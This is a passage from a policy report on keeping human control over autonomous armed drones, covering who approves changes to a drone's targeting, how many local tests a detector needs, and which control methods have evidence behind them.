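| A smaller search area or shorter flight | The commander | Nothing, if the new values are within the tested range |
| The preset for civilian traffic | The commander, on Okafor's advice | The detector, on pictures from local farms |
| New software trained on tractors | The developer, with the army's approval | The detector on old and new cases, then the whole drone |
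| Flights longer than an hour | The developer and the officials who bought the drone | The camera on a low battery |
| Strikes closer to hospitals | The state | The legal case, and the warhead's effects |

The preset is the obvious choice because it wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of non-targets in the developer's tests, but those tests included few farm vehicles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.05 per cent in the local area, testers would need to run the detector on about 6,000 varied local objects without one false alarm. They can run recorded pictures through it overnight, but 500 pictures of the same tractor add little more evidence than one. Even a detector whose true rate was exactly 0.05 per cent would pass this test only about one time in 20, so the army may have to accept less certainty or get a better detector.

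While the tests run, the commander could send the drones out unarmed to look for tanks and have soldiers check what they find. This is slower and puts the soldiers at risk, so brigade may press her to launch armed drones straight away.

She may refuse to use them. Brigade can order her to clear the farms, but it should not be able to make her sign a directive she thinks is wrong. The legal adviser can object, and the developer can decline to vouch for the drone among farms, but neither can stop a launch unless the army's rules or the contract give them that power. The corporal is in the weakest position. A soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order, but an order to fly a poorly tested drone may not be one. The Commission recommends secure channels through which operators can report misuse or malfunctions, but a report might go unread until after the launch.

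A safer process would not depend on anyone's courage. If every directive lapsed when the mission changed, the drones would stay disarmed until somebody signed a new one. In an emergency, a senior officer could sign before the tests were complete, and the record would show who had accepted the risk and what Okafor had told them.

### What has been tried

These methods have very different amounts of experience behind them:

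| Method | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Physical limits, such as safe flight limits and geofences | Aircraft already use systems that enforce safe flight limits, and engineers have adapted them for drones |
| Moral limits | A proposal, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate with automated cars and hiring software |
| Advance control directives | A proposal. Devitt uses Australia as a case study, but notes that it hasn't committed to the idea |
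| Integrators | Long experience with other military technology. The process for AI that Müller and colleagues describe is a sketch of best practice |
| Lifecycle methods | Engineers have long used them for complex systems. Assaad and Hepworth apply theirs to a hypothetical command system |

Assaad and Hepworth say their case demonstrates the model's effectiveness. Because the case is hypothetical, it can show that people could follow the steps, but not that they would end up with a safer system.

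Parts of Devitt's proposal have some practical support. Researchers have built an add-on for a military simulator that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages so people can practise with bad information, though she says it needs more development before anyone can verify it. A spokesperson for the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance boat, says it runs autonomously at sea and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. But handing control back to a person is much easier for a slow vessel in radio contact than for a drone seconds from its target.

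Armies could test directives in simulation by adapting Shattuck's experiment. Several battalions would receive the same mission and the same drones. Half would prepare a directive, and the rest would use their normal briefing. The researchers would then change the mission without mentioning the drones' limits. They would count how many staffs noticed the problem those limits posed and how often the drones did what the commander wanted.
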